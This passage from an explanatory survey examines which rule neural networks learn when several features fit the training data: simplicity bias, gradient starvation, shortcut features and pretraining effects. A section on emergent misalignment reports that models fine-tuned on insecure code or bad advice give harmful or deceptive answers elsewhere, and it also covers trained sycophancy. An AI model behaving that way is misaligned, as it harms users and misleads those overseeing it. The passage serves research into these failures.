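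They suggest that simple rules occupy more of the space. The formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. No procedure can calculate it in general, so they instead found the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each feature's labels with less than 1% training error.

| Feature | Preference rank | Rank by size of shift tolerated | Parameters needed |
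|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | More than 273,000 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly, but the tolerated shifts match it only for the most and least preferred rules. This slightly weakens the argument from volume.

The theory behind the argument is an inequality from earlier work. A network with randomly drawn weights computes a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Complex functions are therefore rare, but an upper bound does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common. Training also does not draw weights at random, so the inequality makes the observed order plausible but does not prove it.

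### Patterns against symbols

An earlier, smaller study, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019), found a similar preference. It used black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each image contained scattered pixels and three small symbols. The class determined whether the pixels were spread uniformly, concentrated in the centre or concentrated in the corners, and how many of the symbols were plus signs and how many were crosses. Either cue was enough to identify the class.

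Fully connected networks were trained on 22,500 images with both cues, and then on images in which the scatter belonged to the wrong class 23% of the time. The results below are for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Training images | Accuracy, scatter only | Accuracy, symbols only | Accuracy, both cues with 23% wrong scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues always right | 96.2% | 33.3% | 75.6% |
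| Scatter wrong in 23% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 87.1% |

When both cues were always right, the network learned nothing useful about the symbols. The last column is better evidence of this, because an image with one cue missing is also unfamiliar to the network. Where the cues sometimes conflicted, the network was right about as often as the scatter was. Networks could learn the symbols, since those trained on the symbols alone reached 100%. But this took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter alone. When the scatter was wrong in 23% of the training images, the network learned to use both cues.

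### Simplicity bias

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple rules *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using only that feature. If all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

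The researchers tested this on images with a handwritten digit (0 or 1) above a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. All four convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had no effect, while replacing the digits left the networks' outputs unrelated to the labels. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

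Even when the synthetic data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfect predictors, the networks used only the simple one.

In a harder test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, whose values fell into seven bands of alternating class, could predict all of them. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, but only about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Without that feature in the training data, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

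These networks had a training accuracy of 98.4% to 99.9%, well above the 95% that the simple feature allows, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions. But they did not learn a rule that worked on new exceptions. This is the patched coincident rule described earlier, with the exceptions memorised one by one. The Waterbirds scores could not distinguish memorising from partial use of the bird, but here the scrambling test could.

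Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result. The data have one feature that needs a single cut, one that needs two, and many coordinates of noise. After a few steps of training, a network with one hidden layer has almost no test error, and its weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The proof assumes small random starting weights, large batches and training of the first layer only. It also assumes both features are perfect predictors, so it does not cover the 95% case.

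The definition is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody can say how many cuts a feature like "looks like a truck" needs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic datasets because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their own rigorous account covers only networks with one hidden layer.

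### Predictive features and available ones

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than the shape of its boundary, such as covering more of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) therefore separates a feature's *predictivity*, which is how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. The paper's synthetic data let researchers change each while holding the other fixed.

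The paper reports that deep nonlinear networks rely on available features more than the best possible classifier would, although statistically only predictivity should matter. It also reports that availability can outweigh predictivity. Shah and colleagues' 95% feature is an example, since it was less predictive than its rivals but much more available. According to the accompanying theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but not in a linear network.

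The divergence rate d gives a measure of predictivity. If labels and features both take values +1 and −1, the average of their product is 1 − 2d, which is 0.90 for the background in the Waterbirds training set. Availability has no such simple formula because it depends on the network as well as the data.

### How an early feature starves a later one

Learning one feature first can also slow the learning of others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights to reduce the model's errors.

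Suppose we train a logistic model on inputs with two features, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, where the label y is +1 or −1. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the first is three times as large. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives the label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Let p be the probability it gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, each training step adds 0.3p to w₁ and 0.1p to w₂.

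| Steps | p, both features | w₁ | w₂ | p, second feature only | w₂, second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.390 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.101 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

After 100 steps, the second weight is 0.46, compared with 2.19 when the model has only the second feature. The first feature has already made the predictions nearly certain, which leaves little error for the second to correct. In a divergence case with x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1, the score is about −3.7, so the model gives the label −1 a probability of about 97.5%, although the second feature points to +1.

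If someone added such cases to the training data at this stage, each would have a p of about 0.975, nearly a hundred times that of an ordinary example. If they made up 1% of the data, they would produce about as much training signal as all the other examples together. This linear model could fit them only by shifting weight to the second feature, but a large network can memorise them instead.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under three simplifying assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights, there are two classes, and only two features interact. Because of the first assumption, the theorem does not cover networks whose internal features change a lot during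 training.

The paper also reports an experiment in which an ordinary network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the clusters slightly, so that a line could just separate them, and the network used the horizontal coordinate alone. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the training method brought back the curve.

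### A proof for the XOR problem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use a proof to study how the intended and coincident rules compete in a network that can learn new internal features. Each input has many coordinates, each +1 or −1. The intended rule is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives the label +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match. The coincident rule uses the third coordinate, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples, so λ is the divergence rate between the two rules.

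Neither of the first two coordinates predicts anything by itself, so a network must combine them before they help, while the third helps immediately. At first, the weights on the third coordinate grow exponentially, and those for XOR, which get a much smaller initial push, stay far behind. As the third coordinate moves the network's scores further from zero, the training signal for XOR shrinks exponentially with the size of the score, as p does in the logistic example.

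According to the theorem, as the number of coordinates grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third coordinate predicts the label correctly and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the third coordinate gave no information about the label.

The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that, with enough exceptions, some units eventually learn XOR while others keep the shortcut. They also analyse a single idealised unit, whose XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when λ is 10%, 0.09 when it is 1%, and 0.014 when it is 0.1%, so making exceptions a hundred times rarer slows the growth nearly thirtyfold.

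The proof covers two-layer networks trained on data with one intended feature and one shortcut. It also assumes fresh examples at every step, so the network never sees an exception twice and has no chance to memorise it. Ordinary training repeats its examples, so the theory does not describe the Waterbirds result, where the network fitted every exception in the training data but got many new ones wrong.

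### Shortcuts as the fastest directions of learning

Another line of theory concerns the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks, this kernel stays nearly constant during training. The error then splits into separate patterns across the inputs, called eigenfunctions, each shrinking at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

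*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) calculates these patterns for a linear network on data in round clusters. The large clusters contain examples where the shortcut works, and the small ones contain exceptions. Directions that point to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

In this analysis, the features learned more slowly may never catch up with the faster ones. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin. With squared-error training, the final weight on a cluster's direction is π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. With two large clusters of 47.5% each, two small ones of 2.5% each and a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they are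 nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore lasts only if examples within a cluster vary.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* finds no inevitable bias in linear networks. According to Lim and colleagues, it assumes very little variation within clusters. Under that assumption, the effect of cluster size also disappears from their own formula, which helps reconcile the two results. Lim and colleagues' result also holds for squared error, so the logistic loss in the starvation example cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

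Lim and colleagues looked beyond linear networks by measuring how closely different labellings matched the patterns a pretrained ResNet-18 learns fastest. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labelling matched better than the correct one. But they had identified each shortcut labelling from the network's predictions, so the comparison explains an outcome they already knew. They also warn that their measure might miss some shortcuts when a stronger one dominates the correct labels.

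### When the easy rule is the right one

Researchers designed most of these experiments so that the easy feature was unwanted, or so that neither feature was wanted. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often the easy feature is unwanted in practice. If the digit-and-vehicle dataset had been meant for training networks to recognize digits, every network would have learned the intended rule. Film reviews are a more natural example, because their opinion words are an easy feature that belongs to the intended rule.

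Learning also needs some bias, as the count of 256 rules showed. A preference for simple rules is a leading explanation of why large networks don't usually become lookup tables. *Gradient Starvation* similarly notes that starving weaker features can prevent overfitting if the strongest feature is the same in training and in use.

The benefit is limited even when nothing changes between training and use, as the feature that was right 95% of the time shows. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

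### Predicting the outcome on a new dataset

These results support a rough forecast of which rule a network will tend to pick, provided someone can name the candidate features and one is much easier to learn than the others. They can compare difficulty by training the planned architecture on each feature alone and measuring the training time or the smallest network that succeeds. The gaps in the experiments above were large. Scatter took 95 passes and symbols took 849, while colour needed 1,200 parameters and orientation needed more than 273,000. Nobody has shown that such measures agree when the gap is small.

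Training on each feature alone requires images in which the other features don't predict the label. Some of these images are divergence cases, and anyone who has those cases can also test the finished model directly. A forecast is therefore most useful before the main training run, when it can guide which exceptions to collect.

The number of exceptions a dataset needs is harder to predict. A 23% rate was enough for the symbols and a 5% rate was not enough for the seven-band features, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that a general threshold lies between the two. The rankings also come from networks that started with random weights, and they may not hold after pretraining, which can change which features are available. Even for networks trained from scratch, results can vary between random starts.

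A network could identify the hospital from Zech and colleagues' X-rays almost perfectly, but the pneumonia network had an AUC of only 0.739 on the balanced patient set, where knowing the hospital did not help. Anyone who knew both results could have been fairly confident that a network would use the hospital wherever the hospital predicted the label. They could not have calculated how much this would lower the score in Indiana.

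## Which rule a pretrained language model tends to pick

Developers who need a language model for a particular task usually start with one that has gone through *pretraining*, in which it learned to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller set of examples for the task, which is called *fine-tuning*. Pretraining can change which rules the model tends to pick, because it may already have learned a feature that a network starting from random weights would need hundreds of passes to learn.

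### Grammar against surface form

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how this order changes with the amount of pretraining. Its dataset, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), uses four grammatical features and five surface features. Anyone can check a surface feature without knowing grammar.

| Kind | Question about the sentence | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
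| Grammatical | Does it have an irregular past verb? | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Grammatical | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Grammatical | Is it a "control" construction? | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Grammatical | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
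| Surface | Is the first word "the"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is it longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Does it contain "the"? | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Is it in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

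(In a control construction, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", it is her sleeping that is likely, not Sue.)

Pairing every grammatical feature with every surface feature gives 20 tasks. In the training sentences for a task, the two features always agree, and their shared value is the label. In the test sentences, they always disagree, so every test sentence is a divergence case. The test sentences also come from different templates and use different words in tasks that depend on vocabulary, so a model can't succeed by remembering the training sentences.

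Warstadt and colleagues summarise the outcome in a *linguistic bias score*, the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. If a model errs equally often on both labels, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of test sentences on which it follows the grammatical rule. A model that follows the grammatical rule 80% of the time then scores 0.6.

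A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because a model that could not detect the grammatical feature might also score near 0. The researchers therefore added nine control tasks, one per feature, in which only that feature predicts the label. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task, they excluded its results on tasks with that feature.

They pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. In all, they did 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

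Most models passed most of the controls, even after only a million words of pretraining, though models with less than 100 million words had trouble with the adjective and control-construction features. So the models could nearly always learn to classify by the grammatical feature when nothing else predicted the label. But when a surface feature predicted the label equally well, all the models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly used the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base chose the grammatical rule with some regularity, and even it often chose the surface rule. Models represent a grammatical feature long before they tend to use it over a surface feature, and most of the pretraining data seems to go into developing that tendency.

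In the second half of the experiment, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences for which the two rules give different labels, and labelled them by the grammatical rule. They call this inoculation.

| Words of pretraining | Share of divergence cases at which the grammatical rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never completely, even at 1% |
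| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there at 0% |

When the features were irregular verbs and title case, ten exceptions, or 0.1% of the 10,000 training sentences, were enough for RoBERTa-base, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. Shah and colleagues' networks, trained from scratch, mostly memorised their 5% of exceptions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it makes sense that a few exceptions have more effect when the network already represents the alternative feature.

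The preference also depended on which surface feature competed with grammar. When the surface feature predicted every training label, most models still favoured grammar over sentence length, but they strongly favoured title case over grammar. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the presence of "the" under this condition. Checking for one word might seem very simple to a person, so how simple a rule seems to people is a poor guide to which rule these models prefer.

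The evidence for the word "eventually" in the paper's full title comes mostly from RoBERTa-base. This model was also the largest size tested, and its pretraining text included news and web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books. These differences could explain some of the change between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Among the smaller models, those with more pretraining still generally needed fewer exceptions.

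### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights (*in-context learning*). A prompt has room for only a few examples, so they often fit more than one rule.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the opinion or the topic. The researchers then asked the models to label 1,200 cases where the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

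The older model, davinci, had only pretraining, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. Both generally labelled reviews by opinion, even when the rival rule was as simple as whether the review ended in an exclamation mark. The digit-and-vehicle networks did nearly the reverse. The two models differed on textual entailment. The table gives the share of divergence cases on which each model followed the rival rule instead of the entailment rule. In the last column, half of the 16 examples contradicted the entailment rule and supported the rival.

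| Rival rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, half the examples for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% | 85.4% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% |

Instruction training seems to have shifted the model's preference towards entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that this training may have included similar tasks, which could explain the shift. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training.

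More surprisingly, the last column shows that the model's answers hardly changed when it was given eight examples in which negation rather than entailment determined the label. Yet when Si and colleagues replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that described the genre, the share for government text or fiction rose from 28.7% to 95.5%. In-context learning may therefore work partly by recognising a known task, and a meaningful word can be a better clue to that task than eight counterexamples. But meaningful labels did not help with word overlap, where the share fell slightly. These tests were run in January 2023 on models that are now far behind the best, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems.

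### Preferences that come and go

MSGS compares models at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show how the preference for deeper rules develops within a run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at many checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from single pretraining runs and found that this preference develops very unevenly.

One test gives the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to run in order, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by an unsolved problem, such as 68 − 60. Doing the arithmetic gives 8, while adding one to the last answer gives 4. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of one). Its accuracy was 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

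Other tests showed similar jumps. In one, the prompt contained around 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens on, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time. But on questions that required a further step, such as who his doctor was, its accuracy varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

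- **Noisy evaluation.** The same checkpoints had stable scores on ten common datasets, so the model's general ability was not jumping around.
- **A misleading metric.** Accuracy can jump when the underlying probabilities barely move. The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
- **Unstable optimisation.** One more training step hardly changed the answers, even with a large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.
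- **Too little training.** The models had between 9 and 90 times the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for their size.

Their own explanation is that the parts of a network that compute the general rule compete for limited capacity with the parts that continue a pattern, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which parts dominate. In a preliminary test, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected from the original run because it had favoured one rule or the other. Text selected for either rule stabilised the model on that rule, while random text left it switching between the two.

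This experiment supports the claim about data better than the claim about capacity, because it doesn't vary capacity. The 7-billion-parameter model used the pattern more often, which gives the capacity claim some indirect support, but larger models differ in other ways too. It's also odd that the text matters so much, since the developers shuffled it at random, which makes any two long stretches of it similar on average. The model must be so close to evenly split between the two rules that small differences in the text can change which one it uses.

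The switching also varied between datasets. In another test, the prompt reversed the labels of reviews, so that positive ones were marked negative. Checkpoints that followed the reversed labels on one set of film reviews did not reliably do so on another (the correlation was 0.43). A single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a model's general preference, and the MSGS curve might have looked rougher if Warstadt and colleagues had tested many checkpoints from each run.

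Wen and colleagues also tried to use the complexity of each checkpoint's internal activity to predict whether it would follow the general rule. Activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, sometimes varied in more independent ways in the successful checkpoints than in the others, and sometimes in fewer. The simplicity bias of networks trained from scratch therefore does not carry over to pretrained models in any obvious way.

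### Bad in one domain, or bad in general

A fine-tuning set made up of one narrow kind of harmful example is also ambiguous. Suppose every example is a medical question with a harmful answer. Both "give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers" fit the data. The two rules differ only on questions outside medicine, and the training set contains none.

Models often learn something close to the second rule. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected.

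In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. They first had to produce a model that had learned the narrow rule, which was difficult. In the group's early experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. When they added good advice from other domains, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data being bad medical advice, and with much less than that it learned neither rule well. Every example of good advice is a divergence case, so even five divergence cases in every six examples were not enough to teach the narrow rule, whereas RoBERTa-base needed only one in a thousand to prefer irregular verbs to title case.

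What worked was a direct penalty on change outside medicine. The training loss became

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other advice.

The KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's word probabilities differ from those of the original model, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but it does not learn that rule under ordinary fine-tuning.

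The broad solution had a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one and achieved it with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, since adding random noise to the trained weights raised its loss more slowly. When Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the broad one. They also report that the broad solution is more influential on pretraining text, which would make sense if pretraining had built a general notion of bad behaviour that fine-tuning could reuse.

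The difference in loss is weaker evidence than the return to the broad solution. The researchers trained the narrow solution with an added penalty, which usually makes a model fit the original data a little worse. They had removed the penalty by the time the model returned to the broad solution.

The broad rule may fit even the medical examples better because the narrow rule needs an internal check for whether the question is medical, and the training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a broad model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.90, while a narrow model gives 0.95 when its check works but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases where it fails. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28, compared with −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, for the broad model. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the check might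 almost never fail, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to look for another way to get a model to learn the narrow rule. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, though the search covered only some of the possible schedules.

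### Is the effect brittle, or just ordinary?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence is less robust than it looked. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced broad misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then reversed most of it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect, as if the model had become resistant.

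The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second risky round made the model misaligned again. In the original data, length was a spurious feature that separated safe from risky advice well, though nobody had intended the model to learn from it. This result is a reason to doubt claims that a little safe data cures the problem. It casts less doubt on the original finding, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They tested only one model, mainly on one kind of advice.

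Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the same pretraining run on insecure code and found that some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. A study that uses only one checkpoint could therefore find either effect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) accept that the spread is real but consider it ordinary generalisation. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning the model, they recorded its activations for each question and measured how far these were from the average activations for the training examples. After fine-tuning, they had another language model rate how harmful its answers were.

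Models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased as distance increased. Zhang and colleagues similarly report that activations before fine-tuning can predict alignment scores afterwards. If harm decreases with distance, neither "bad in this domain" nor "bad everywhere" quite describes what the model learned.

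The correlation somewhat overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each network. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, without changing its meaning, could change the average harm rating by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance did not predict these changes.

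The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or compared insecure code with the same content written as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. This suggests that subjects such as "medical" or "financial" may be the wrong way to define domains, since the model may generalise more readily from one piece of advice to another than from code to advice.

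Li and colleagues disagree with Soligo and colleagues about what different misaligned models have in common. Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different datasets produced the same direction in activation space, and that adjusting activations along it could control the misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed the similarity among advice datasets, but not between medical advice and insecure code. On the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. There may be a shared direction for bad advice, but apparently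 not for every kind of bad behaviour.

Their case against a popular explanation, that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, is less persuasive. When they prompted models to act evil, harm no longer fell with distance on average, with a mean correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same four models. But the results varied widely, from −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, to +0.69 for Gemma. A prompt and a change to the weights might also invoke the same persona with different strength across topics. The experiment shows that the two methods produce different patterns of harm, but a persona could still be part of the cause.

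These papers are all consistent with the comparison between the narrow and broad solutions, because a broad rule can be easier to learn than a narrow one and still have effects that weaken with distance, depend on the format and vary between checkpoints.

### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

The surveyed experts failed to foresee the spread, but it may be possible to forecast it from measurements. One kind of forecast concerns the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. If every training example has the same system prompt, the data does not show whether a behaviour belongs to that prompt or should appear everywhere. (Inoculation prompting relies on the model learning the first of these.)

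Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and mentioning goblins, with 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus the average rate under the others. Before training, they measured how far the model's activations under each prompt were from those with no system prompt. Learning tended to be narrower when this distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

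They then reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001 by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did with no system prompt. The effects of later training under the playful prompt spread more widely. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for flattery, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. This makes it more likely that the distance is related to the cause, though the small change for goblins suggests that other things matter too.

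Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast the spread from behaviour inside the training domain. They fine-tuned five models from several families to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic (excessively agreeable), using many different training settings. For each model they compared the rate of the behaviour in the training domain, p_in, with the rate in another domain, p_out. The two rates followed

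Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of questions in the other domain. At 84% in medicine, the forecast would be 58%.

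For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). In a stricter test, which fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

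Changes to the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread to new domains by weakening what the model learned in the training domain. Training only the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three layers. The sycophancy line stayed close to p_out = p_in in both cases, so the model was about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain.

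Both domains in these tests contain requests for advice, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is the easy case. Nobody has shown that the same kind of line connects medical advice with, say, a coding task. Mukherjee and colleagues' method also needs estimates of α and β, which for a new pair of domains requires fine-tuning several models and testing them on questions from the second domain. Those questions are divergence cases for the narrow and broad rules, so someone still has to build the first test, although the forecast can remove the need to test every later model.

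## Building divergence cases by crossing features and editing examples

Once someone has named a rival rule, they can often build the inputs on which it disagrees with the intended rule. A two-by-two table shows which inputs to build. For the stars-and-moons images, the rows are the shape and the columns are the location:

| | Star quarters | Moon quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Star | In the training set | Missing |
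| Moon | Missing | In the training set |

The shape rule and the location rule give the same answer in the filled cells and different answers in the missing cells, so any image that belongs in a missing cell is a divergence case.

### Recombining the parts

The most direct way to fill the missing cells is *crossing*, which means recombining parts of existing examples. For stars and moons, this only requires moving the shapes. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers of two X-rays.

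After two features are crossed, a third can still coincide with one of them. Moving the stars and moons, for example, did not separate shape from size. Crossing all three features, with two values each, gives a table of eight cells. For a small star in a moon quarter, the shape rule gives "star", while the location and size rules both give "moon". If the model answers "star", that counts against both location and size. If it answers "moon", other cells must be tested to find out which of the two it used.

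In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. The two nearly always agree in photographs, because cats have cat fur. The researchers first removed the texture by reducing photographs to black silhouettes or outlines, and networks did much worse than people on these images. But the networks had never seen a silhouette in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers also crossed the two features in *cue-conflict images*, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. These images contain both cues, so the network's answer indicates which one it followed.

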